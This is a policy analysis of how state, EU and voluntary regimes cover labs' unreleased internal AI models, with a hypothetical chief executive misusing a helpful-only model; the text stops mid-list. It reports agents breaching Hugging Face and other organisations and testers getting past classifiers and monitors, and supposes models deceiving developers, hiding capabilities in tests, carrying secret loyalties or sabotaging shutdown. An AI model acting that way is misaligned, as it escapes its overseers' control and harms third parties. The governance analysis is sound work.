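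Where a system is used may matter more than either argument. Putting a system into service for one's own use counts only if the use is in the EU. The Commission would have a reasonable case if engineers in a lab's Paris office worked with an unreleased model every day, but a much weaker one if a chief executive in San Francisco ran the model on American servers for a private project.

Even if the act applies, it is unclear whether the Commission could stop internal use. The clause on restriction and withdrawal applies to making a model available on the market, and a lab that keeps its model internal isn't doing that. The Commission would instead have to argue that suspending a project is a way of reducing risk, and it could do so only after an evaluation had raised serious concern.

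The Code of Practice, which labs can sign to show that they comply with the act, requires signatories to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. But Kwon and Casper point out that signatories must give the Commission a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, the Commission mainly receives the lab's general safety framework, along with reports of any serious incidents.

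### Voluntary access in Britain and America

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the government but has no legal power to demand them, though labs have shown it a good deal anyway. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute and its American counterpart access to unreleased versions of their classifiers. Government testers found ways past the classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before release with the model's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

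This gives testers closer access for judging what a model can do than any American state can demand. But the lab decides which model they see, and testing it would not reveal what an executive uses it for.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

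| Rule | Does it reach a model that is never released? | What must a lab report, and how fast? | Who can verify it? | Can anyone order internal use to stop? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Yes | Internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, quarterly or on the lab's own schedule; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No independent body | No | $1 million per violation |
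| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, with a link to New York | Summaries to the Department of Financial Services, quarterly unless it agrees otherwise; incidents in 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | No independent body | No | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027, some duties from 2028) | Yes | Summaries to the state's emergency agency, quarterly or on another agreed schedule; incidents in 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Independent auditor, from 2028 | No | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
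| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Disputed | Safety framework and, under the Code, serious incidents in 2 to 15 days, to the AI Office | AI Office | Uncertain | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | If the lab agrees | Nothing | The institute, if the lab agrees | No | None |
| White House accord | Depends on each company's controls | No legal duty | External auditor | No | None |

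### Three gaps, and what has changed since January

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a US federal bill that Congress has not passed. They found three gaps in how these rules treat internal models, and the new state laws have narrowed some of those gaps.

They call one gap scope ambiguity, meaning it is unclear when internal use triggers a duty. Their main American example is that California and New York expect a lab to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines the word. They overstate the problem by describing extensive use as the threshold at which duties begin. The word appears only in the list of topics a framework must cover, and the duty to send summaries applies to any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, however limited the use. A more serious weakness is that the lab decides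 what its assessments examine. New York's office could partly fix this by rule once the act takes effect.

Another gap arises because the checks are fixed while the systems keep changing. A lab that retrains a model every day need not publish an update if it judges each change immaterial, however large their combined effect. The European Code ties new assessments to changes in capability, computing power or access to tools, but the provider still judges whether a change is large enough to require one. None of the laws passed in 2026 removes this discretion.

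The remaining gap, information asymmetry, has narrowed most. Regulators cannot ask about a system if they do not know that it exists. Kwon and Casper considered New York's disclosure statements a partial solution because they identify the companies, though not their internal systems. Illinois now requires a similar statement. Kwon and Casper also found that neither California nor New York could independently verify reports, and that New York did not protect whistleblowers. Both findings still hold, but Illinois has since legislated for audits and whistleblower protection. Other industries have been supervised more closely for decades. American nuclear plants, for instance, have on-site government inspectors who can see monitoring data in real time.

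### What labs could disclose

Charnock and colleagues set out what a useful report on internal models would contain. They ask labs to describe:

- what the models can do, how they differ from public ones and how much computing power they use;
- what tasks they perform, and how long they work without human direction;
- what safeguards the lab has in place and how it has tested them;
- which uses it forbids, who has access and how it reviews its own rules.

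Labs would publish a general account and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts. They would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. The main objections are that a rival could learn about a lab's research strategy, and that news of a large shift of computing power to internal work might speed up the race between labs. Confidential reporting largely addresses these objections, but it does less about another risk the paper mentions, that a lab may avoid examining its own practices closely if it has to disclose what it finds.

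For labs that find the full list too burdensome, Charnock and colleagues pick out four priorities: the worrying model behaviours a lab monitors and its planned responses, how far its internal models exceed its public ones, its safeguards, and the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews. These are sensible priorities for detecting a misbehaving model, but they leave out who has access and what they use the model for, which might reveal misuse by an executive.

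The paper's definition of an internal model has a similar effect. It covers models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, training and maintaining core systems, so it would exclude a model that a chief executive used only to plan a political campaign.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can hardly verify such reports without access to the models and the systems around them. But they think labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because others can later hold their published frameworks against them. That seems right for a lab that wants to be trusted, but a leader who is hiding misuse has a strong incentive to mislead.

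Outside access has produced better evidence than written reports alone. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment, though no law required them to.

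The paper wrongly describes New York's confidential reports as already compulsory. The act does not take effect until January 2027. Until then, California is the only one of the three states where a lab must send such summaries.

### A chief executive plans a political operation

Suppose the chief executive of a large Californian lab wants voters to reject a proposed tax on data centres. He uses a helpful-only version of an unreleased model to plan a covert campaign, and only he can read the project's logs. The campaign would include fake local news sites, thousands of messages from nonexistent residents, and a chain of front groups to hide who is paying.

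The lab would have to mention this in its next summary only if it had assessed the project as a catastrophic risk. The text that AGORA reproduces defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A manipulated vote is unlikely to meet either threshold.

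The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder. Here the model does what its user wants, and he approves every step.

The campaign is not a critical safety incident either. Three of the four kinds involve injury or death from tampering with a model or losing control of it, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the chief executive told the model to hide the project from the company's monitoring, the model would arguably be deceiving its developer, even though an officer of the developer gave the order. But the deception would still have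 to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a covert campaign poses none under the act's definition. A secretly loyal model that corrupted its successors would be more likely to qualify.

Suppose the chief executive also has the model break into the computers of the campaign for the tax. The act's list includes cyberattacks, but only those that happen without meaningful human oversight, so the more closely he supervises the attack, the less likely it is to count. If he instead left his agents unattended for a weekend and they caused $2 billion of damage to hospital networks, the lab would have to report it within 15 days of discovery, after the harm was done.

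The lab's own framework might give the attorney general another basis to sue. If the lab promised in it that staff would log and review all use of helpful-only models, secretly exempting the chief executive could breach the framework, and a public claim that the lab was following it could be misleading. The attorney general could sue over either without proving a catastrophic risk, but would first have to discover the exemption.

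Authorities could learn of misuse from an employee. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the act. An engineer who noticed an unexplained demand for computing power would probably not be in that group and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large labs must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, though they need not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. Warnings about a chief executive tend to reach the chief executive, and this exception helps prevent that, provided that someone else in the company can act on them.

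Police and prosecutors have the strongest powers in this example. If the front groups broke campaign finance law or the model broke into a computer, investigators could seek a warrant, seize records and bring charges. They would need evidence to get the warrant, and SB 53 does not require the lab to send them any. The official at the Office of Emergency Services might never hear of the project. If a summary did mention it, the official could ask questions, but the act does not oblige the lab to answer them.

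New York and Illinois use the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so the result would be much the same. Europe's Code of Practice comes closer to covering this case, because signatories must assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. But it probably wouldn't cover a Californian executive targeting Californian voters with a model that never reached Europe.

Legislators wrote SB 53 to deal with disasters, and they did not design the reports it requires to expose most of what a lab's leaders might do with an unreleased model. That limit is defensible, because an emergency office that collected reports on executives' political activities could itself be abused.

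### Penalties and enforcement

Even when SB 53 applies, its fines are small for a leading lab. Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that the company's annualized revenue had reached almost $70 billion by late September. At that rate, OpenAI takes in enough to cover the maximum penalty for one violation in about seven and a half minutes. A repeat violation in New York or Illinois could cost it about 23 minutes of revenue.

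A lab could violate SB 53 several times, but its violations are unlikely to be as numerous as Meta's in New Mexico, where the state's consumer law let jurors count breaches on the scale of Facebook's user base. Violations of SB 53 are missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a framework. A hundred of them would cost at most $100 million, about half a day's revenue for OpenAI.

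Europe's maximum fine is much larger, at 3 per cent of annual turnover. For a company with turnover of $70 billion, that is $2.1 billion, or 11 days' revenue. The calculation uses turnover from the previous financial year, so the maximum for a fast-growing lab is less than 3 per cent of its current annual revenue.

There is little enforcement to report. The laws of New York and Illinois were not yet in force in December 2026, and the Commission had gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only four months earlier. Neither Kwon and Casper nor Charnock and colleagues mention a penalty under SB 53, though both wrote early in its first year. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The FTC enforces federal consumer protection law, not the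 state AI acts, and an investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law.

The public cannot yet tell how much labs have reported. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual totals of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. California's law does not require a similar count of labs' summaries on internal use, so a lab could stop sending them without anyone outside the office noticing.

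## Consequences that come from others than a regulator

California's Office of Emergency Services cannot order a lab to stop using a model. But the lab's engineers could refuse to run it, its cloud provider could disconnect it, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive. A defender of transparency laws can therefore argue that an agency needs no enforcement power, as long as the people with power over the lab find out what it is doing. The times in the table are rough estimates, measured from when a group has the information it needs.

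| Group | What it can do | How fast | What it must know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Refuse the work, resign, leak or report it | Hours to days | That the project exists and what it is for |
| Board | Question or dismiss the chief executive | Days | Enough to convince a majority of directors |
| Customers | Buy from another lab | Weeks to months | That a company they pay is misusing a model |
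| Investors | Sell their shares or refuse new money | Minutes if the company is listed, otherwise months | That the misuse threatens their returns |
| Rival labs | Publicise the misuse, recruit the lab's staff | Days to weeks | What the other lab is doing |
| Suppliers of computing power | Cut off rented machines | Hours, if the contract allows it | What the lab is using the machines for |
| Private litigants | Seek damages or a court order | Usually years | That someone has harmed them, and who |

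### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence for this argument is that labs stopped some of their work in 2026 without a legal order. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic found that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, after further incidents with its agents.

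OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, also asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach had not triggered California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed its part in it voluntarily. OpenAI proposed extending the act to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition makes no exception for attacks that a human supervises, so it might cover a chief executive who has a model break into a political opponent's computers. But the company that the chief executive runs would do the monitoring.

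All these incidents were accidents, so the leaders of both companies had their own reasons to pause work and fix the problems. A chief executive who had ordered an attack would have no such reasons. The pauses are good evidence that a lab can stop work within weeks when its leaders agree that something has gone wrong, but they are little evidence of how leaders would respond if misuse they intended were exposed.

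### Employees

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in September, and pressure from staff may have contributed to his change of mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) attributed the change to the speed of recent progress and the Hugging Face breach. He used the same phrase as "Pacing the Frontier", a letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI labs. Shortly before his essay appeared, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, which Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits with making safety concerns mainstream.

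Labs listen to researchers partly because they compete to hire them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward, but he gives no figures. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some applicants praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job.

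Staff can organise most easily around something they can all see, such as the pace of development. But perhaps only four people know about a chief executive's private project, so if one of them talks, the chief executive has at most four suspects.

In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but staff who are unsure which conversations their employer permits will probably have fewer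 of them.

SB 53 forbids a lab from retaliating against covered safety staff who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The act protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate, but not reports to a journalist or the lab's cloud provider. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

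These limits matter more for misuse by leaders than for accidents. A safety researcher is well placed to notice a model that deceives its testers, but an accountant who pays an odd invoice may be more likely to notice a leader's private project. Only California's general whistleblower law would protect the accountant. It would help if the project involved hacking, but perhaps not if it was a hidden lobbying campaign that broke no rule.

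A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. It would cover employees and contractors in any job, whether they report serious dangers to the public or violations of federal law. The bill went to a Senate committee, and Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

### Boards and investors

OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Five days later, after most of its staff had threatened to leave, the company announced his return. A board can act within a day, but it needs the staff to accept its decision. The directors gave the public few details, and more transparency might have strengthened the board by winning over some employees.

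OpenAI's directors now have a clearer duty. The company has since become a public benefit corporation, which can pursue a public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change only after securing 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed the restructuring, is that directors making decisions about safety and security may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A chief executive could not defend a dangerous project to them by pointing to its profits. Because OpenAI made this promise to two attorneys general, it should also be harder to drop than a policy the company wrote for itself. But directors get most of their information from management, which can leave things out. Lehman's board, for example, never learned of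 Repo 105, the accounting device the bank used to make its debt look smaller.

Investors will soon have more influence over Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, but they will probably not use it to restrain the company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that emerging technologies develop in the direction that makes money, and notes that Anthropic is advertising a $30 trillion market while its chief executive calls for restraint. Shareholders would have reason to punish misuse that exposed the company to lawsuits. But if a covert campaign defeated a tax on data centres, their shares would be worth more, and they might prefer not to investigate.

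### Customers, rivals, suppliers and courts

Customers do not seem to have punished OpenAI for the Hugging Face breach. Axios put the company's annualized revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September, two months after the breach became public. Many businesses have built products on a lab's models, so switching is expensive. The nearest alternative, Anthropic, had disclosed breaches of its own.

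Amodei made a public promise in his September essay, and the heads of three rivals, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. An endorsement takes little effort, though, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between labs are legally challenging and would need government support. A lab that discovered a competitor's misuse could expose it or copy the method. If a secret model gave one company an advantage in trading or lobbying, its rivals might decide they needed one too.

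A cloud provider has the most direct control over a lab that rents its machines, but it would struggle to tell what the lab is doing with them. According to The New Indian Express, a data centre training an AI model's successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes when seen from outside. A provider would be reluctant to cut off one of its largest customers on suspicion alone, and some providers also invest in the labs they supply.

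Private lawsuits are even slower. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation, but he thinks liability is not enough to ensure safety without regulation. His reasoning applies even more strongly to secret misuse. For example, residents who read messages from fake neighbours may never learn that a model wrote them, let alone whose model it was.

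### Evaluators with desks inside the labs

Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators is the most ambitious attempt to inform outsiders without a regulator. Each frontier company would give a team from an independent organisation ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. Amodei proposed this because, although Anthropic's reports already run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singles out that sentence as an important admission. Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan in September, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

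Anthropic began on 15 October with METR. Its announcement, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), says that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, describes three tiers of access:

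- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions.
- METR, so far alone in the third tier, has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

METR can tell the public what it finds, because Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions about risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can redact only narrowly defined information, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An engineer worried about a private project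 could therefore talk to METR's researchers.

Employee-level access is of limited use when the suspect is the chief executive. If Anthropic's risk assessment teams could not open a project's logs, METR probably couldn't either. METR would have to notice indirect signs, such as missing computing power, or hear about the project from one of the few people involved.

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but those supervisors work for agencies that can impose penalties or close a bank. Even the teams that the SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had inside Lehman for its last six months did not use the influence they had. METR has no enforcement power and its only sanction is publication, so its effect depends on how the groups in the table respond.

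An evaluator can find a problem without being able to insist on a solution. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around all the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaw, but the institute could not verify the final version. Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

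OpenAI's version of embedding is much narrower than Anthropic's. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, which thezvi examines in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in one very large training run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

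thezvi welcomes the work but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge, because the projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Two of the publication rules would matter a great deal in a case of misuse. Transluce may not tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI only uses internally. Apollo may publish something it heard from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can at least say that it refused.

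Redactions are a problem even when a lab cooperates. In November METR published an analysis, separate from the embedding programme, that found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could help other companies go faster too. That is a fair reason, but a leader with something to hide could give the same one. METR can reduce the problem by saying how much the missing material matters. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, METR had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

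Evaluators also depend on labs for access. METR is funded by donations, which gives it some protection, and it has a conflict-of-interest policy, but labs have given it access to models and credits to use them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and no law requires either company to keep them, so a chief executive who feared what METR might find could decline to renew the arrangement. A well-known evaluator's departure would warn the public, though the lab could explain it as a dispute about trade secrets.

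### Promises that leaders can rewrite

Employees, journalists and evaluators can hold a lab to its published safety policy, but the lab's leaders can change that policy. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models and promised that the company would define each level of safeguards before reaching the one below it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, it had not defined the fourth in the detail it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a later revision, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

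In February 2026 Anthropic made a larger change by removing its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported this in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Karnofsky (2024) made a reasonable case for letting companies revise their policies in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He compared early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases, tests and improves. Waiting for risk science to mature could take decades, and rigid rules written too early might be bad. He expected frequent revision and thought critics should worry more about companies that never revised anything.

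This argument is persuasive for technical thresholds, which nobody knew how to write well in 2023, but weaker for a pledge to pause. Such a pledge is valuable because it binds a company that has strong reasons not to pause, and competition is the most predictable of those reasons. Anthropic paused some work that August, six months after dropping the pledge, so it evidently did not need the pledge to respond to an accident. But a promise that leaders can withdraw offers very little protection against misuse they intend.

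SB 53 gives some of these promises legal force because a large lab must follow the framework it publishes. But the lab may amend its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It may also make promises in a separate document. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy would not breach the framework the law requires.

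### Confidential reports and automated staff

A confidential report reaches none of the groups in the table, and SB 53 does not provide for the Office of Emergency Services to warn a lab's independent directors or its cloud provider. A legislature could improve this without giving the office power to stop anything. For example, it could let the office inform directors who are independent of the chief executive, though those directors would still have to be willing to act.

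Unlike others who could respond to misuse, employees may know about it without any report. Their value as a check depends on how many of them the misuse requires. Suppose each person involved has a 10 per cent chance of refusing to take part or reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 88 per cent with twenty people (1 − 0.9²⁰) and 19 per cent with two. Real chances are not independent, since a chief executive would choose loyal colleagues and frightened people watch what others do, but a smaller team is still easier to keep quiet.

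AI that can do the engineering lets a lab work with a smaller team. Forethought warns that a leader could develop weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle, and that strikes and civil disobedience might lose their force once AI can replace the people taking part. A leader would no longer need even their own supporters. The employees' letter, with its 1,100 signatures, can influence labs because they still need the people who signed it.

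Labs could try to build the missing refusals into the AI. Forethought recommends that AI systems used for AI research refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty, and that a lab's security prevent even senior executives from accessing a model without guardrails. The first measure does little without the second, because a chief executive can switch to a helpful-only version. Forethought counts government oversight among the protections that even a powerful leader cannot remove alone.

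## Legal triggers: what should allow an agency to step in

A legal trigger is the event or finding that entitles or obliges an agency to act. If a legislature wants the official with the confidential report to be able to suspend a lab's project, it must specify what event counts, how certain the agency must be that it has occurred, and whether the agency may or must act.

A legislature might let the agency suspend a model only after the model has killed people and a court has seen proof. That rule would rarely interrupt honest work, but it would act too late to stop a leader who had already got what they wanted. If the law instead required the agency to suspend any project it had some reason to suspect, the agency would miss little misuse but could halt much of a lab's research.

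### Which events could count

Harm is the easiest trigger to prove, because there are victims and damage to point to. A trigger based on harm suits accidents that might happen again. It does little against a leader who will be beyond punishment if he succeeds. It also comes too late for a covert political campaign, which will already have influenced voters by the time officials count the votes.

An agency that may act on imminent danger can step in sooner, but it has to predict what will happen. An inspector who sees a cracked mine roof can predict a collapse fairly well. The danger in a chief executive's private project comes mostly from what he intends, which an inspector may not be able to tell from the logs.

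An agency could instead act when a test shows that a model has a dangerous capability, such as writing working exploits. The test can take place before anyone uses the model. But the leading labs' newest models would probably meet this trigger within months of one another, and the result would not distinguish an honest lab from a dishonest one. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, relies on such criteria. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), they include the ability to accelerate AI research and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) objects that labs have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding them makes a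 law apply. A leader with a secretly loyal model could also have it hide the capability during the test.

Legislators can avoid relying on predictions by forbidding specific conduct. For example, a law could forbid anyone at a lab, including the chief executive, to run a helpful-only model unless staff outside the project can read the logs. The agency would have to show only that someone ran the model when those staff could not read the logs. It would not need to prove a motive or estimate the harm.

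Obstructing an inspection can also be a trigger. Under American drug law, if a factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection, the medicine made there counts as adulterated and nobody may lawfully sell it, even if the regulator has found nothing wrong with it. A similar rule for AI labs could let an agency suspend a project if the company refused to show its logs or lied about them, so the company could no longer protect the project by hiding it.

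Forbidden conduct and obstruction are the most promising triggers for catching misuse by leadership before it does harm. Both still depend on the agency learning that the project exists. A leader could also technically comply by choosing two loyal colleagues to read the logs, so the law would have to specify who appoints the readers and who can dismiss them.

### On-the-spot orders and court orders

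Under the US Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the mine operator to withdraw miners from the affected area and keep them out until the danger has passed. The inspector doesn't need a judge's permission, and the operator can appeal only after receiving the order. A danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can correct it, so the inspector needs a reasonable expectation of harm rather than proof.

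The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covers most other workplaces. An OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger must warn the employer and the workers, and recommend that the Secretary of Labor seek a court order. A judge can issue a temporary order without hearing from the employer, but it lasts at most five days. If the Secretary arbitrarily or capriciously fails to go to court, workers at risk can ask a judge to compel the Secretary to do so.

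A mine inspector's power to issue orders on the spot works partly because the inspector is in the mine. The 1977 act requires at least four full inspections of every underground mine each year, and inspectors can look at the roof themselves. An official who reads a company's own summary has much weaker grounds for an immediate order. The same power would make more sense if inspectors had access to a lab's systems, or if an order covered one project rather than the whole company.

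The workers' right to sue may be the more useful feature for AI. Supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank had discretion to act but kept delaying. With a similar right, an engineer who had reported a hidden project to an agency could ask a judge to make the agency decide.

Even strong powers over single hazards can leave a dangerous company in business. In 2009 inspectors issued 48 withdrawal orders at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, using a related power for repeated serious violations. Such orders end when the operator corrects the violation. In April 2010 an explosion at the mine killed 29 miners. Similarly, if a suspension ended when a chief executive closed his project, he could start another unless repeated breaches led to a harsher sanction.

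### A duty to act at set levels

After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, Congress concluded that bank regulators had waited too long to deal with failing institutions. In 1991 it introduced prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take certain steps as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly the owners' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The table gives the levels that applied during the 2008 financial crisis. Risk-weighted assets are a total in which risky loans count in full and safe government bonds count for little or nothing. Tier 1 capital is the kind that absorbs losses most reliably.

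| Category | Total capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, as a share of total assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
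| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | At least one stronger measure, such as selling shares or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Not used | Not used | Receivership or conservatorship, normally within 90 days |

A bank is critically undercapitalised when its tangible equity, a stricter measure of the owners' stake, is 2 per cent of total assets or less. A bank that fails any one measure falls into the lower category. Since 2015 the rules have required more tier 1 capital and included a fourth measure.

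The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in a June 2011 report, *Bank Regulation*. Every bank that went through prompt corrective action for lack of capital and then failed cost the deposit insurance fund money. As a share of assets, the losses were about as large as at failed banks that had not gone through it. The office blamed the capital trigger, because a bank's capital usually falls after trouble has appeared in its loans, earnings or management, and by then it may be too late to save the bank. Regulators had discretion to act on the earlier signs but did not do so consistently. The office recommended that they consider additional triggers.

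Silicon Valley Bank never reached the trigger. It counted as well capitalised until the week it failed, partly because the rules let it exclude unrealised losses on many of its bonds from its capital calculation.

A legal duty to act prevents an agency from hesitating only after the measure that triggers it has changed. An AI law would therefore need a measure that changes early and that a lab's leaders can't easily adjust. AI has no measure as standard as bank capital, but one candidate is the share of a lab's computing power that goes to projects its safety staff cannot inspect. The law might require an agency to open an inquiry when that share reaches 1 per cent and suspend the projects at 5 per cent, though these numbers are only illustrations. A leader could misreport the share, but investigators could at least compare it with records of what the machines were running.

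### The AI Kill Switch Act

Several bills before Congress would give a federal agency some power to intervene, but none had become law by early December 2026. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems or cut off particular users, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do either. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

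The department may give such an order once it determines that a covered incident has occurred. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
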